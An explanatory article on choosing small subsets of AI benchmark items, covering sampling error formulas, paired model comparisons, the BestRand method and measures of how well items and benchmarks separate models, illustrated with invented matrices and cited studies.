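# Choosing a Small Set of Benchmark Items That Separates AI Models Well

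## What a benchmark item tells an evaluator

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare AI models or track their progress. Each question or task is called an item and gets its own score. An item can be a multiple-choice question about chemistry, a programming problem with an automatic test, or a long task in which the model works as an agent, taking many steps in a software environment. The headline figure is usually the average score over all items.

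Many benchmarks have thousands of items, and running a strong model on all of them is slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often run only a subset and infer from the answers how the model would do on the rest. Researchers call this benchmark compression. Whether it works depends on how much information each item adds beyond what the others provide.

### The response matrix

A response matrix is a table with one row per model and one column per item, where each cell holds that model's score on that item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter, allows a cell to be binary (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), a number between 0 and 1 for partial credit or a pass rate over several attempts, or empty if nobody ran that model on that item. On agent tasks, a row stands for a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and handles its errors, because the scaffold also affects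 the result.

Real matrices vary widely in shape. The chapter lists one with 93 models and 4,751 items for BFCL, a test of calling software functions, and one with 128 models and 89 items for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Empty cells are rarely random. In the matrix for LiveCodeBench, a growing collection of programming-contest problems, 11.2% of the cells are empty because evaluators ran the older models when the collection was smaller.

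The matrix below is invented, and much tidier than any real one.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 = 83% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4/6 = 67% |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 = 33% |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 = 17% |

All four models pass item 1 and all four fail item 6, so neither item helps rank them. Items 3 and 4 have identical columns, so item 4 adds no information once the results on item 3 are known. Items 2, 3 and 5 are enough to tell all four models apart. Item 2 separates D from the rest, item 3 separates A and B from C and D, and item 5 separates A from B.

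With real models, item 4 would be worth a little more than that, because a model that passes a task once may fail it on the next attempt. A second item with the same pattern averages out some of this randomness.

Items like item 1 are common on benchmarks that models have nearly mastered. In October 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in its use of the CritPt v2 benchmark, because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. It now scores models on the other 40. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on those and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both models solved the dropped 30 every time, they would score 84% and 78% on all 70, so the order would be the same but the gap would fall from 11 points to 6. Dropping the 30 questions could make much weaker models harder to tell apart, since some of those questions may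 be the ones that separate them.

*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, classifies this kind of filtering as a borderline case of compression because nobody tries to recover the original score from the remaining items. The survey also points out that whether an item is redundant depends on which models are in the matrix and what the evaluator wants to know.

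### Why evaluators cut benchmarks down

The price of a given level of AI performance has been falling for years, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running the benchmarks in its data had stayed flat or gone up, because larger models offset the savings.

In June 2026, one run of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, cost about $2,200 with Claude Fable 5, the most that Artificial Analysis (2026) had seen for any model. The company's Intelligence Index combines nine benchmarks. Based on its published item and repeat counts, a full run covers 5,156 items and takes 6,252 attempts, because some items are run three or five times. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, generated 275 million output tokens (the word fragments that developers bill for) on the Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. At the list price of $40 per million,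 the output alone would cost $11,000. Developers who test many variants of a model pay a bill like this for each one.

A full evaluation can take months for groups that run models on their own machines. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) estimated that its planned evaluation would take roughly 200 days. It kept all 164 items of HumanEval (short programming problems) but drew only 200 of the 1,319 in GSM8K (school mathematics) and 280 of the 12,032 in MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam across 14 subject areas), which cut the estimate to about 7 days. The paper studied speed, memory and energy use, and said that it did not need a fine-grained ranking of models. Its samples may be too small for an evaluator who does need one.

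### Four goals that call for different items

Evaluators usually cut a benchmark down to estimate the full score, rank models, measure an underlying ability, or predict performance on other tasks. A subset that works for one of these goals can fail at another, as the invented matrix shows.

An evaluator might first try to estimate each model's full score by running only items 2, 3 and 5, which account for all the differences between the models' scores. Estimation error is the absolute difference between a model's true score on the full benchmark and the score estimated from the subset.

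| Model | Full score | Plain average of items 2, 3 and 5 | Estimation error | Reweighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 100% | 17 points | 83% |
| B | 67% | 67% | 0 | 67% |
| C | 33% | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| D | 17% | 0% | 17 points | 17% |

The plain average is off by 8 points on average, and by 17 at both ends, although the evaluator kept every item that separates anything. The last column repairs this by accounting for the missing items. Item 3 counts twice, once for itself and once for item 4; item 1 adds a point for everybody and item 6 adds nothing:

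estimated score = (1 + item 2 + 2 × item 3 + item 5) / 6

Three items now recover all four scores exactly. So for this goal the evaluator needs items that can stand in for the others, plus a rule for turning the answers into an estimate. How papers summarize the error over several models also matters. Many report the mean, while *MINCE* (2026), a method for choosing a subset's size, uses the worst case. In the example, the mean error is 8 points and the worst is 17.

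The plain average was already good enough for ranking, since it puts A, B, C and D in the right order. Researchers measure such agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from -1 (the order reversed) to 1 (the same order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both orderings place the same way, minus the number they place oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs. A subset that swapped B and C would get five right and one wrong, so tau would be (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of rank positions. For the same swap it is 0.80, so a tau from one paper and a rho from another are not comparable. Tau also depends on how ties are handled. Item 3 alone gets four pairs right and leaves two tied, which makes tau 0.67 if ties count as zero and 0.82 under the common correction called tau-b.

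A subset of items can also have a high rank correlation and still get the most important comparison wrong. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, so a subset that swaps the best two models and orders every other pair correctly has a tau of 0.998. Ling and colleagues warn that a subset can preserve the overall ranking and still reverse close models or distort the gaps between them. An evaluator who only has to choose between models A and B needs just item 5 from the matrix.

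Measuring an ability means placing the model on a scale that does not depend on the benchmark's particular mix of easy and hard items. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, does this by estimating item difficulty and model ability together. The most useful items are those whose difficulty is close to the model's ability. Item 2 helps measure a weak model but adds little for a strong one. Item 6 did not help separate the four models above, but it is the most useful item in the set for testing a model stronger than A.

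Saying that a model has an ability also claims more than reporting its score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a companion chapter, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items come from a popular tutorial website. Scores are stable from run to run, but the top models are the ones that trained on the website and memorized its solutions. Adding more of these items would only measure memorization more precisely, and a subset that perfectly reproduced the full score would have the same problem.

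To predict performance on other tasks, the evaluator has to look at the content of the items, which the matrix leaves out. Suppose item 3 is about contract law and item 4 is about protein chemistry. Their columns are identical, so an evaluator who only needs the full score can drop one of them. A laboratory choosing a model should still want the chemistry question, because four models each getting the same result on both items is very weak evidence that performance in one subject predicts performance in the other.

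Similar columns can also have a trivial cause. In *Position*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,000 items from a test of simple deduction by how models had scored on them. For example, a model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asked what Emily is afraid of. The items fell into three clusters according to which animal was the right answer, apparently because some models tended to answer with certain animals. An evaluator who picked one item per cluster to cover different kinds of deduction would instead have picked items with different animals as the answer.

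### Source models and target models

The reweighting formula came from the results of four models that had already run every item. These are called source models, and an evaluator uses their results to choose the subset or fit a predictor. A target model is a new model that runs only on the subset. Public records can supply the source results. Jiang and colleagues' OpenEval repository holds more than 8 million item-level responses and scores on over 225,000 items. Some methods need far less data. For example, *MINCE* used seven source models in its main setting.

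The formula was built to reproduce the source models' scores, so its success at that is little evidence that it works. It has to be tested on a new model. Suppose model E passes items 1, 2 and 3 and fails the rest. Its true score is 50%, between B's and C's, but the formula gives 67% because it assumes that any model that passes item 3 also passes item 4. Estimating the score of a target model that resembles the source models, as E does, is interpolation.

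Model F passes all six items, but the formula gives it 83% because no source model passed item 6 and the formula does not account for that item. F also ties with A, which it should beat. This is extrapolation, where the target model is stronger than the source models or differs from them in some other way.

Both errors are 17 points, but they would behave differently on a larger benchmark. With hundreds of items, some models will pass the kept item and fail its twin while others do the opposite, so much of that error cancels. F's error doesn't cancel, because every model that starts solving items like item 6 will get too low an estimate, and the shortfall grows as models improve. An evaluator usually runs a new model because it may be better than the old ones, so estimating its score usually means extrapolating beyond them.

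### Early history

Most of the tools for analyzing benchmark items come from the testing of people. Jiang and colleagues cite work from 1950 for measuring an item's difficulty by the average share of its points that test takers earn. They cite a 1963 paper for measuring how well an item separates strong from weak test takers by correlating scores on it with scores on the rest of the test. Professional test developers try out items on a representative sample of people before using them, then revise or drop the ones that work poorly. Source models serve as that sample for benchmarks, but they weren't chosen to be representative.

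Language researchers took up these ideas in earnest only around 2020. Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, fitted IRT to the leaderboard of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and argued that leaderboards should account for differences in item difficulty and discrimination. Perlitz and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models*, asked how much of HELM, a large suite of language benchmarks, an evaluator could skip before the rankings became unreliable. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, both published in 2024, used earlier models' answers to pick small subsets of existing benchmarks.

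The models in those studies are long out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. The literature has grown quickly since 2024, and methods for selecting items have become more complex, but Ling and colleagues report that plain random sampling can remain competitive with them.

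## How many items a random sample needs

Random sampling is the simplest way to shorten a benchmark. The evaluator picks items at random, runs the target model on them and uses the plain average to estimate its score on the full benchmark. This method needs no source models, and the evaluator can use basic statistics to calculate the likely size of the error in advance.

### The error of one model's score

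Suppose the full benchmark has N items and the evaluator draws k of them. The model's score on the full benchmark is p, and σ is the standard deviation of its item scores. For items scored pass or fail, σ² = p(1 - p), so a model that passes 70% of the items has σ² = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

If the draws were independent, the average of k of them would have a variance of σ²/k. But evaluators don't draw the same item twice, which links the draws slightly: after a passed item comes out, the next one is a little more likely to be a failed one. To find the strength of this link, imagine drawing all N items. Their total is the same every time, so its variance is zero. That variance is the sum of N single-draw variances and N(N - 1) covariances between draws:

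Nσ² + N(N - 1) × covariance = 0

Each covariance is therefore -σ²/(N - 1). For k draws, the variance of the total is kσ² - k(k - 1)σ²/(N - 1), which simplifies to kσ²(N - k)/(N - 1). Dividing by k² and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate over all the subsets the evaluator could have drawn:

standard error = (σ/√k) × √((N - k)/(N - 1))

The second factor, the finite-population correction, is close to 1 when the subset is a small part of the benchmark and falls to 0 when the subset is the whole benchmark.

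If a model scores 70% on a benchmark of 1,000 items and we randomly draw 100 of them, the first factor is 0.458/10, or 4.6 points. The correction is √(900/999) = 0.95, which lowers the standard error to about 4.3 points. Roughly 95% of random subsets give a score within two standard errors of the full-benchmark score, so this model's estimate could easily be anywhere from 61% to 79%.

| Items drawn | Standard error, 1,000-item benchmark | Standard error, 12,032-item benchmark |
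|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 points | 6.5 points |
| 100 | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 250 | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

The second benchmark, which is the size of MMLU-Pro, is twelve times larger than the first. Small subsets of the two still have similar errors, because the error depends much more on the number of items drawn than on their share of the benchmark. A rule like "keep 10%" therefore produces very different errors on different benchmarks. For a model scoring 70%, the standard error is 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and about 11 points on HumanEval, where 10% is only 16 items.

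An evaluator can solve the formula for the number of items needed to reach a chosen standard error. Without the correction, a standard error of 2 points requires 0.21/0.02² = 525 items. The correction reduces a count k₀ to k₀N/(N - 1 + k₀), giving about 345 items for the smaller benchmark and 503 for the larger one.

### Which score the error describes

The correction is right only if the evaluator wants to know the score on this particular benchmark. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the US standards agency's February 2026 publication AI 800-3, calls this score benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, the score a model would get on the wider set of similar questions. In the example, running all 1,000 items eliminates the sampling error in benchmark accuracy, but the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 1.4 points because the 1,000 items are themselves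 a sample from that wider set.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) takes the second view and treats every benchmark as a sample from an infinite supply of questions, so its formulas have no correction. NIST found that on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the usual uncorrected calculation gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. NIST advises stating which of the two accuracies is the target and choosing the formula accordingly.

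NIST also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty, treating the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. With results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks, this method gave narrower error bars for generalized accuracy. However, it requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

Items that come in groups can give less information than the same number of independent items. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss several questions at once. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, and they were about three times larger when he allowed for this grouping. Since standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, DROP's questions give about as much information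 about generalized accuracy as 1,000 independent ones. An evaluator estimating benchmark accuracy should also allow for the grouping when drawing whole passages, but the formula above holds as it stands when drawing individual questions at random.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 73%, and the evaluator wants enough items for the gap to equal two standard errors. The standard error of the gap must then be 1.5 points. If each model gets its own random sample, the two variances add up:

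k = (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27) / 0.015² = 0.4071 / 0.000225 ≈ 1,810 items per model

Now give both models the same items, and suppose they disagree on 10% of them. B alone passes 6.5% of the items and A alone passes 3.5%, which produces the 3-point gap. On each item the difference between the models is 1, -1 or 0. Its mean is 0.03 and its variance is 0.10 - 0.03² = 0.0991:

k = 0.0991 / 0.000225 ≈ 440 items

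Testing the models on the same items reduces the number needed by about three quarters. Neither figure includes the finite-population correction, which would reduce the 440 to about 306 on a 1,000-item benchmark.

The reduction in sample size depends on how often the two models fail on the same items. If A's failures were unrelated to B's, one model would be right and the other wrong on 41% of the items, and the evaluator would again need 1,810 items. The table shows how many items are needed for other gaps to equal two standard errors, with A always at 70%.

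| Gap | Separate samples (per model) | Shared items, 20% disagreement | Shared items, 10% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 636 | 316 | 156 |
| 3 points | 1,810 | 885 | 440 |
| 2 points | 4,116 | 1,996 | 996 |
| 1 point | 16,636 | 7,996 | 3,996 |

Miller calls the paired comparison a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practical. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, also highlights paired testing but prefers Bayesian methods to significance tests.

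Two standard errors is a fairly weak target for planning. If the true gap is exactly that large, the measured gap will pass the usual 5% significance test only about half the time, because it is as likely to fall below the true gap as above it. Miller's sample-size formula lets the evaluator set this chance. Raising it to 80% takes about 860 shared items in the example instead of 440. In Miller's illustration, which uses slightly different assumptions, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 items.

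An evaluator who only wants the better model to come out ahead needs fewer items. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) used several hundred open models to find, for each subset size, the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which the subset ranked two models correctly at least 80% of the time. With 10 random items from MMLU, the older exam that MMLU-Pro builds on, the gap had to be 20 points. For models 2 points apart on MMLU-Pro, they suggest at least 500 random items, which got the order right more than 90% of the time. The formula above gives a similar answer for the same gap, with about 410 to 820 items needed to get the order right 90% of the time at 10% to 20% disagreement.

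Yauney and colleagues also compared random sampling with four methods that choose items using source models' results. Anchor Points, the best of the four on very small subsets, was clearly better than random sampling there. With ten items, it could reliably order models 4 points apart on MMLU-Pro. With about 250 items or more, random sampling was competitive with all four methods.

Similar models are much harder to order. Most of the study's 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, no method could reliably order the 51% of pairs that scored within 5 points of each other. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within 2 points.

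The best model in that data scored 59% on MMLU-Pro, which is weak by current standards. When models score near the top of a benchmark, the variance is lower, but the gaps between models are also smaller. If two models score 95% and 96% and disagree on 3% of the items, it takes about 1,200 shared items for the gap to equal two standard errors, which is more than many benchmarks have.

### Why one unlucky subset shifts every score

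Testing models on a shared set of items helps compare them because models tend to fail on the same items. This similarity is a problem when estimating the scores themselves, because a random subset with too many hard items gives nearly every model too low a score.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, worked out how large this effect is. (This is a separate paper from the survey of 119 papers, although some people worked on both.) They define the common shift as the average signed error over all the models, which is the same as the difference in average difficulty between the subset and the full benchmark. Over repeated random draws its standard deviation is

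s = σ × √((N - k)/(k(N - 1))) × √(ρ + (1 - ρ)/M)

where M is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between two models' item scores. Everything before the last square root is simply the standard error of a single model.

In the earlier example, the standard error was 4.3 points for 100 items out of 1,000. If ρ is 0.5, the common shift has a standard deviation of 3.4 points with five models and 3.1 points with 100. Adding more models leaves it at about 3.1 points, because (1 - ρ)/M shrinks toward zero while ρ stays the same. If the models failed independently, the standard deviation with 100 models would be 0.4 points.

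The average estimation error over the models is always at least as large as the common shift, so with the 20 models in this example, at least 11% of random subsets will have an average error above 5 points. The error averaged over all possible subsets is 3.5 points regardless of the correlation, but a high correlation makes the error somewhat smaller than that for most subsets and much larger for a few. This is why Ling and colleagues describe random sampling as almost enough but unstable.

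The formula assumes that all models have the same σ and that every pair has the same correlation. Both assumptions fit fairly well, though neither is exactly true. On the 50 benchmarks the paper lists, an average of 99.4% of model pairs had positively related item scores. The paper attributes this to shared architectures, overlapping training data and training models on other models' outputs.

The shift mostly cancels when all the models run the same subset, but not when an evaluator compares a new model's subset score with an older model's published score on the full benchmark. If item-level results for the older model exist, the evaluator should first use them to recompute that model's score on the subset.

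### BestRand

BestRand is Ling and colleagues' method for avoiding the unlucky subsets. It draws many random subsets and uses a few source models, called probes, to pick one of average difficulty. With the default settings it works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool four times the size of the subset (or take the whole benchmark, if that is smaller) and run five probe models on it.
2. Calculate each probe's average score on the pool.
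3. Draw 128 random subsets of the wanted size from the pool. For each one, calculate the five probes' average scores and add up the squared differences from their pool averages.
4. Keep the subset with the smallest total. Run every target model on it and take the plain average as the estimate.

For example, suppose two probes score 70% and 50% on the pool. On one candidate subset they score 74% and 55%, for a total squared error of 4² + 5² = 41. On another they score 71% and 49%, for a total of 1² + 1² = 2, so BestRand ranks the second subset higher. Step 3 reuses the recorded answers, so checking more candidates takes almost no extra computation.

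BestRand can remove only the part of the common shift that shows up in the probes' scores. If those scores explain 60% of the variance in item difficulty, even perfect matching leaves √0.4, or 63%, of the shift's standard deviation. BestRand also does not reduce errors specific to one target model.

### How well BestRand works

Ling and colleagues tested it on 70 benchmarks, keeping between 2% and 50% of the items. For each benchmark, they used five models to build the subsets and then estimated the scores of 5 to 20 others. The competing methods all use the five models' answers. Anchor Points, tinyBenchmarks and ZipBench group similar items and keep one from each group, and SparseEval trains a predictor of the full score. The table shows each method's mean estimation error, in points, when it keeps 10% of the items.

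| Method | 44 text benchmarks | 16 multimodal benchmarks | 10 agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 2.67 | 2.61 | 4.82 |
| Random sampling | 3.17 | 2.94 | 5.48 |
| ZipBench | 3.03 | 3.28 | 5.53 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 3.26 | 2.88 | 5.96 |
| Anchor Points | 6.78 | 6.66 | 7.84 |
| SparseEval (neural network) | 11.70 | 14.00 | 12.65 |
| SparseEval (linear) | 22.25 | 25.21 | 24.74 |

BestRand's error averages about 3.3 points over all 70 benchmarks and all six subset sizes, modestly lower than random sampling's average of about 3.8. Every leading method has larger errors on agent benchmarks, probably because several of them are tiny. For example, Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks, so a 10% subset contains only nine.

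BestRand does more to prevent bad draws. Ling and colleagues counted how often each method did worse than random sampling's average, and how often its error would have been among the worst 30% of random draws. On average, BestRand's rate was 50.2% lower than those of random sampling, ZipBench and tinyBenchmarks.

BestRand's benefit varies a lot between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, keeping 10% of the items gives an average error of 1.14 points with random sampling and 0.72 with BestRand. On GPQA, the errors are 4.68 and 4.53. This difference fits the theory, because the common shift seems to account for more of the error on HellaSwag. The standard deviation of random sampling's error across draws is 56% of the average error on HellaSwag, compared with 22% on GPQA.

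BestRand hardly improves rankings over random sampling. Averaged over subset sizes from 5% to 50%, Spearman's rho on the text benchmarks is 0.921 for random sampling and 0.922 for BestRand. On the agent benchmarks it is 0.870 for both. The theory predicts this, because a shift that all models share doesn't change their order.

The main comparison puts the learned methods at a disadvantage, because five models are very little data for fitting a predictor. SparseEval's errors of 12 points and more probably reflect this shortage of data more than the method itself. In a separate test on 12 text benchmarks, Ling and colleagues supplied up to 1,000 construction models, and the learned methods improved as they got more data. BestRand had a clear lead only when there were few models. With hundreds or thousands, it was comparable to the best alternatives. So its advantage in the table applies to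 evaluators who have little source data.

A wider comparison on the same 12 benchmarks, with five construction models, included 15 competing methods. BestRand had the lowest average error at 2.52 points, followed by ZipBench at 2.68 and plain random sampling at 2.89. All the other methods did worse than random. Four that choose items using only the question text, mostly to spread the subset over different topics, had errors between 5.1 and 5.8 points. DatBench, which picks the items that best separate strong models from weak ones, had an error of 10.4. Items chosen this way can rank models well but still give inaccurate estimates of their scores, as in the invented six-item matrix.

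BestRand still had the lowest average error when the target models differed from the probes. With 20% of the items kept, older models as probes and newer ones as targets, its average error was 1.73 points, compared with 2.01 for random sampling and 2.15 for ZipBench. With weaker models as probes and stronger ones as targets, the figures were 1.74, 2.02 and 2.43. Every method that learned from past results did worse than random sampling in these tests.

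Results on two simulated driving benchmarks were similar. On Bench2Drive, which scores 220 routes on four measures, a random half of the routes gave an average error of 1.99. BestRand reduced this to 1.89 when it matched the probes' success rates alone, and to 1.47 when it matched all four measures.

The probes still require data, however. Ling and colleagues report that BestRand needs 51.3% of the construction data that the learned methods use, on average over the six subset sizes. But the pool grows with subset size, from 8% of the benchmark for a 2% subset to 80% for a 20% subset and the whole benchmark for a 50% subset.

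An evaluator could also spend the same money on a larger random subset. When choosing 100 items out of 1,000, running five probes on a pool of 400 items takes 2,000 runs. BestRand's error on text benchmarks at this ratio is about 16% lower than random sampling's. Drawing about 136 random items instead of 100 would give the same reduction and add about 36 runs per target model. If all runs cost the same, BestRand is therefore the cheaper way to reduce the average error only with more than about 56 target models. That threshold is much lower if the probes are far cheaper to run than the targets or their results already exist, although existing results also allow other corrections, such as a regression fitted on top of a random subset.

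## Measuring how well items and benchmarks separate models

An evaluator who has a response matrix from source models can measure how much each item helps tell models apart, rather than sampling items at random.

### Counting the pairs an item separates

Suppose k of M source models pass an item and the rest fail it. The item separates every model that passed from every model that failed, which makes k(M - k) pairs. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so the possible counts are:

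| Models that pass | Pairs separated | Share of the 66 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 or 11 | 11 | 17% |
| 2 or 10 | 20 | 30% |
| 3 or 9 | 27 | 41% |
| 4 or 8 | 32 | 48% |
| 5 or 7 | 35 | 53% |
| 6 | 36 | 55% |

The count equals M² × p(1 - p), where p is the share of models that pass. It is therefore highest for items that about half of the source models pass. The count changes little near that midpoint, so an item that four of the twelve models pass separates almost as many pairs as one that six pass. An item that eleven pass still separates the one that failed from all the others.

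*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) counted these pairs for IndiaFinBench, a set of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, using the answers of twelve models. The shares of separation in the second and third rows below are calculated from Pall's figures.

| Models that pass | Items | Share of items | Share of all pairwise separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 12 | 148 | 36.5% | 0% |
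| 1 or 11 | 72 | 17.7% | about 13% |
| 2, 3 or 10 | 52 | 12.8% | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 134 | 33.0% | 68.9% |

A third of the items, 134 in all, account for more than two thirds of the separation. The boundaries are partly arbitrary, because an item that three models pass separates as many pairs as one that nine pass, yet only the second counts toward the 134. Adding the 52 items in the third row gives 186 items, which account for about 87% of the separation.

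All twelve models passed 143 of the 148 items that don't separate them, and all twelve failed the other five. As with the physics questions that Artificial Analysis dropped, removing these 148 items would widen the gaps between the models without changing their order. The best model would still be 59 questions ahead of the worst, but its lead would grow from 14.5 to 22.9 percentage points. The larger lead would not be stronger evidence, because the two models would still differ on the same number of questions.

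### Checking the direction with item-total correlation

Pair counts leave out which models passed. An item that only the weakest models pass can have the same count as one that only the strongest pass. The item-total correlation tells them apart. It is the ordinary correlation, over the source models, between the score on one item and the total score on all the other items. (Leaving the item out of the total stops it from correlating with itself.)

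Here is an invented example with six models and three items:

| Score on the other items | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Item-total correlation** | **0.88** | **0.10** | **-0.88** |

Each item separates 9 of the 15 pairs of models. Item X orders all nine pairs the same way as the rest of the benchmark, Y orders five the same way and reverses four, and Z reverses all nine. Item response theory replaces the correlation between results on an item and results on the rest of the benchmark with a discrimination parameter, which is estimated jointly with item difficulty and model ability.

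A negative value like Z's often means something is wrong with the item. If the answer key is wrong, strong models lose the point for giving the right answer, and weaker models gain it when their wrong answer matches the key. Ambiguous wording can have a similar effect. But the item may also be sound and test a skill that the generally weaker models are better at.

An item's correlation can also be negative by chance. With only twelve source models, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.3, so an item whose true correlation is 0.2 will show a negative one about a quarter of the time. An evaluator should therefore read such an item before deleting it.

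Errors are common even in carefully made benchmarks. FrontierMath is a collection of original, very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The correlation would not have caught all of them. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a faulty grader that had failed correct answers from models including GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5 Pro. If a grader rejects every correct answer and all models fail, the correlation can't be calculated, and the item looks sound but too hard. Epoch AI found many of the errors by using AI models to look for them. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that this review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a full human review would follow.

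*Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that does not depend on the total score. It compares models of different sizes within one family and counts how often the larger model fails an item that the smaller one passes. The published scores imply that this happened in about 1% of comparisons on ARC, which contains school science questions, and about 12% on SIQA, which asks about social situations. Weak models can pass some multiple-choice items by guessing, so the SIQA figure doesn't mean that 12% of its items are faulty.

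### Measuring separation for a whole benchmark

The main measure in *Benchmark²* is the discriminability score. It multiplies the relative spread of the models' scores by the square root of the share of pairs with a meaningful gap:

discriminability = (standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of model pairs more than 2 points apart)

Qian and colleagues calculated this measure for 15 benchmarks using 11 open models. They regard values above 0.4 as good and below 0.2 as minimal. Three competition mathematics benchmarks, OmniMath (0.79), OlympiadBench (0.76) and AIME 2024 (0.74), scored highest. ARC scored lowest, at 0.11.

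Some of these differences arise because the formula divides by the mean score, which gives hard benchmarks higher values. On MATH-500, a mathematics test with 500 problems, the models scored from 49% to 87%, and the discriminability is 0.16. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, they scored from only 11% to 32%, but its discriminability is 0.31.

The formula also has no term for sampling error, so it can give a high value to pure noise. If eleven identical models each have a 20% chance of passing any item on a 30-item test, the standard deviation of one model's score is √(0.2 × 0.8/30), or 7.3 points, and the best and worst of the eleven will typically be about 23 points apart. Nearly 90% of the pairs will differ by more than 2 points, because a difference of even one item is 3.3 points. The discriminability score is then about 0.3, twice that of MATH-500, even though the models are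 identical. On AIME 2024, which also has 30 problems, the models scored from 0% to 53%. That range is too wide for chance alone, but chance could easily explain many of the smaller gaps.

Separability with confidence intervals accounts for this kind of noise by measuring the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. In the invented test with eleven identical models, it would be close to zero. On IndiaFinBench, the intervals that Pall reports do not overlap for about 15 of the 66 pairs (23%), although 47 pairs (71%) differ by more than 2 points.

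Requiring that confidence intervals not overlap is too strict for models that ran the same items. With IndiaFinBench's 406 items and scores around 80%, two 95% intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 8 points. The average pair of models disagrees on 22.9% of the items, and at that rate a paired test needs a gap of only about 4.6 points to be significant at the 5% level. About half of the 66 pairs have a gap at least that large. Even that count is somewhat optimistic, because the 406 questions come from only 34 documents, and one document supplied 63 of them.

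Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, consider a different kind of noise. A model's score moves up and down during training even when the model has almost stopped improving. In their data, one model with a billion parameters varied over a range of 1.7 points on the harder part of ARC during its last 30 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from late in training. They define the ratio as follows:

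- Signal is the gap between the best and the worst model, divided by the mean score. The models should have used similar amounts of computing power in training.
- Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, divided by its mean.
- The signal-to-noise ratio is the first divided by the second.

The test of the ratio used models trained on 25 different collections of text. It measured how often two small models ranked in the same order as the two larger models trained on the same collections. When this agreement is high, developers can choose training data by experimenting on small models, which are cheaper to train. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with this agreement. Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with it.

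GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, had a ratio of only 1.2. Chance alone would spread the scores of 25 equally good models over about 3.9 standard deviations, so a ratio that low is no evidence that the models differ. Models with 150 million parameters predicted the order of the billion-parameter models on GSM8K 46% of the time, no better than chance. When Heineman and colleagues instead measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, the ratio rose to 7.0 and the agreement to 77%. A high ratio did not always come with high agreement. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, had a ratio of 27.9 but an agreement of only 68%.

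They also ranked the subjects of MMLU by this ratio and kept the best 16. The smaller set correctly predicted the order of the larger models 2.6 percentage points more often than the full benchmark. There is weak evidence that subjects with many labeling errors tend to have low ratios. Of the 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their items, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so chance alone would put about seven there.

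| Measure | What counts as separation | Noise it allows for | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminability score | Relative spread, and gaps above 2 points | None | One score per model |
| Separability | Pairs with separate confidence intervals | Which items are in the benchmark | Each model's score and interval |
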